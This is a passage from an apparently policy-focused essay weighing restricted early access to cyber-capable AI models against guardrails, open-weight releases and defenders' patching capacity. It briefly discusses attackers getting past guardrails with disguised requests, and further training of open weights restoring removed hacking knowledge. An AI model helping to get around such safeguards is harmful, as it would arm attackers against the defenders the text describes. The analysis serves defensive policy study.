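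His claim about severity is better supported. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Small teams use severity to decide what to patch first, so exaggerated ratings waste their time. Garrity also counts 18 flaws that had already been patched when Anthropic reported them. Other people were evidently finding some of the same flaws, so a discovery loses value while it waits for review.

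Attackers were known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that Garrity credits to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic implied. It could also mean that patches arrived in time, or that other attacks went unnoticed.

Companies patch much faster when they own the code, even without access to the most powerful model. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 100 a day, compared with about three a day for the open-source flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

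### Epoch AI's review of Mythos

A head start is also worth less if defenders could have found the same flaws with the models they already had. In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined this for Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test the ability to build exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

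The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Twenty-one large organizations disclosed serious flaws at a rate 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits, so the rise may have come from much more searching rather than from a better model. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, but only one was real, and its severity was low. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than those tools had.

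Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was probably fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity. A model that builds exploits well can prove that a suspected flaw is real, which saves human time. Garrity's later figures cast some doubt on the severity ratings, but not on the value of proving flaws this way.

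Carbon's lead over other models was large on ExploitGym but small on finding and patching flaws. During the thirteen days, a Fairwind partner could probably have found many of the same flaws with Argon, which was already on sale. Carbon would mainly have helped by showing which flaws an attacker could use, and so which to patch first. That is useful to a team with a backlog, but its programmers would still take as long to write each patch.

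### Small organizations and volunteers

Restricted access usually goes to organizations that already have security teams. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, does not oppose trusted-access programs, but it urges Congress to fund help for the groups most likely to miss out: open-source projects, small and medium-sized businesses, and operators of critical infrastructure such as local utilities. It also warns that if defenders keep working at human speed, attackers will find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

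The best reply is that a patch also protects people who never joined the program. If the booking company fixed its software, all two thousand clinics would benefit. To help volunteers directly, Anthropic also created a $35 million fund of Claude credits in August for organizations that help open-source maintainers secure their projects, SecurityWeek reported.

Credits pay for model use, but maintainers mostly lack time. Some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed longer to design patches. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had yet to assess nine. If each rejected report took a volunteer one evening to review, the 19 would take almost three weeks of evenings. Anthropic said in June that it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and deploying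 the patches. Money for people to review reports and write patches would probably help these projects more than early access to a stronger model.

### Leaks and misuse

Giving vetted users direct access to a permissive model carries another risk, because a user might turn dishonest or have their login stolen. Anthropic acknowledged this risk when it extended Mythos 5 to more customers in August. It designed its scanning service to return findings "without the model becoming accessible to those who might misuse it".

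Admitting more defenders makes it more likely that someone will steal access to the model. Suppose every partner gives eight people access, and each login has a one-in-10,000 chance of being stolen during a restricted release. The chance that a thief gets at least one login is about 4 percent with 50 partners and about 40 percent with 650. The theft rate is invented, but the obvious way to stop leaving out small organizations is to admit more of them, which increases the risk of theft.

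A provider can reduce the risk by giving each defender only the abilities the work requires. Anthropic published a test of this for Claude Opus 5.5, using 50 tasks that simulate whole cyberattacks. For an ordinary customer, the guardrails blocked every task at the first prompt. At Defense Access, the lowest tier of its verification program, they blocked 46. At Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as without guardrails. A stolen login would therefore give an attacker little help at Defense Access but everything the model can do at Red Team Access.

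A scanning service restricts access further, because its users never work with the model directly. Anthropic offers one that runs on Mythos 5, and Google could offer a similar one with CodeMender. But someone could still submit stolen code, so the provider has to check who owns it. Scanning is also a poor substitute for direct access when a security team needs to attack its own network as an intruder would.

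### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Vetting cannot control a model that anyone can download. On 4 November, a week after Google announced Carbon and six days before its general release, the Chinese company Moonshot made the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro public. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. That lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Removing the material is a more durable safeguard than training the model to refuse, because a jailbreak cannot bring out knowledge the model never acquired. But anyone with the weights can train the model further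 and restore some of the missing material. CSIS notes that open-weight models have either no guardrails or ones that users can easily remove.

For any flaw that Kimi could find as well as Carbon, the defenders' lead was therefore at most a week. Nobody outside Google can say how many flaws that covers, and a score on a single hacking test doesn't show that the two models are equal. The security startup AISLE goes further, claiming that even some small open models can recognize several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, and much easier than building an exploit, which is where Mythos Preview and Carbon stood out.

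Defenders can also use open models, and a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending Google any code. The best reply to the objection is that open-weight models have generally trailed the leading ones. In the summer, Representative Ro Khanna cited estimates that Chinese models were three to six months behind. If that was still true in November, Kimi did not end Carbon's lead in building exploits. But Kimi's jump on the hacking test suggests the gap can close quickly, and the summer estimates may already be out of date.

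### Guardrails compared with delay

If open-weight models were three to six months behind Carbon, attackers would get an equally capable model without guardrails between late January and late April 2027. The booking company's timetable ends on 26 December, at least a month before that. The defenders' lead was thirteen days if attackers could get around the public Carbon's guardrails on 10 November. If the guardrails hold until an open-weight model catches up, the lead is three months or more and also extends to defenders who had never heard of Fairwind.

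Guardrails that last only two weeks after general release give defenders more time than the thirteen-day restricted release did. This is the best argument that guardrails, together with the continuing restriction of Carbon for Cyber, matter more than the delay. Guardrails also keep protecting people who are slow to install patches, whom a short delay helps least.

The argument depends on guardrails resisting determined attackers, and there is little public evidence that they do. In Anthropic's test, the guardrails blocked all 50 tasks, which shows that they stop plain requests but not that they stop disguised ones. In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had guardrails strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview safely. The following month it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, so either its guardrails improved very quickly or its standard for a safe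 release changed.

Google said it would use the restricted release to improve Carbon's guardrails. If the testers found a serious flaw, those thirteen days may have led to months of protection. The guardrails probably mattered more than the delay, which was most valuable as a chance to test them. Google could support that view by publishing what the testers found and what it changed.

### The August letter and its measures of success

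Google had already endorsed a way to judge programs like Fairwind. On 27 August 2026, it joined more than 100 companies and organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, in signing an open letter about a brief "defenders' window" before AI-enabled attacks become widespread. *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) reported that banks and security firms also signed, and within days the list passed 200.

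OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, a joint statement, asks organizations to fix their most dangerous weaknesses first and to find other ways to protect systems they cannot patch without disrupting an essential service. It asks governments to expand trusted-access programs faster, and AI companies to provide money, training and hands-on help as well as models. It also proposes measuring security companies' progress by how many organizations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks, and whether their repairs hold up.

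Smith agreed with the letter's diagnosis but pointed out that the letter sets no deadlines, budgets or targets, so nobody could show that the effort had failed. Several signatories also sell the defenses the letter urges people to buy. He suggested that customers hold them to the three measures, for instance by asking how many repairs fail when retested, or what the promised help costs a 200-bed rural hospital and how many such hospitals have enrolled.

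The three measures suit Fairwind well, even though the letter addresses them to security companies. They track results, while most published numbers about AI and security track discoveries, so a program could find 100,000 flaws and still score zero on all three.

Google appears to have published no such results for Fairwind or Carbon, nor a count of the flaws that outside partners found or patched. It reports more than 650 partners, but a partner that hasn't installed a patch is no better protected than before. Google has also given individual examples. Kovacs reported one of them, a critical vulnerability that Argon found in software used by hospitals worldwide. One flaw in widely used software can matter more than a thousand minor ones, but an example doesn't show how often the program succeeds or whether the hospitals have installed a fix.

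Containment speed is probably the wrong measure for a program that focuses on finding and patching flaws before an attack. The other two measures are practical. Google could ask each partner how many confirmed flaws it had patched after 30, 60 and 90 days, how many of those patches passed a second test, and how many machines had them installed. Publishing the answers as totals would give attackers almost no useful information.
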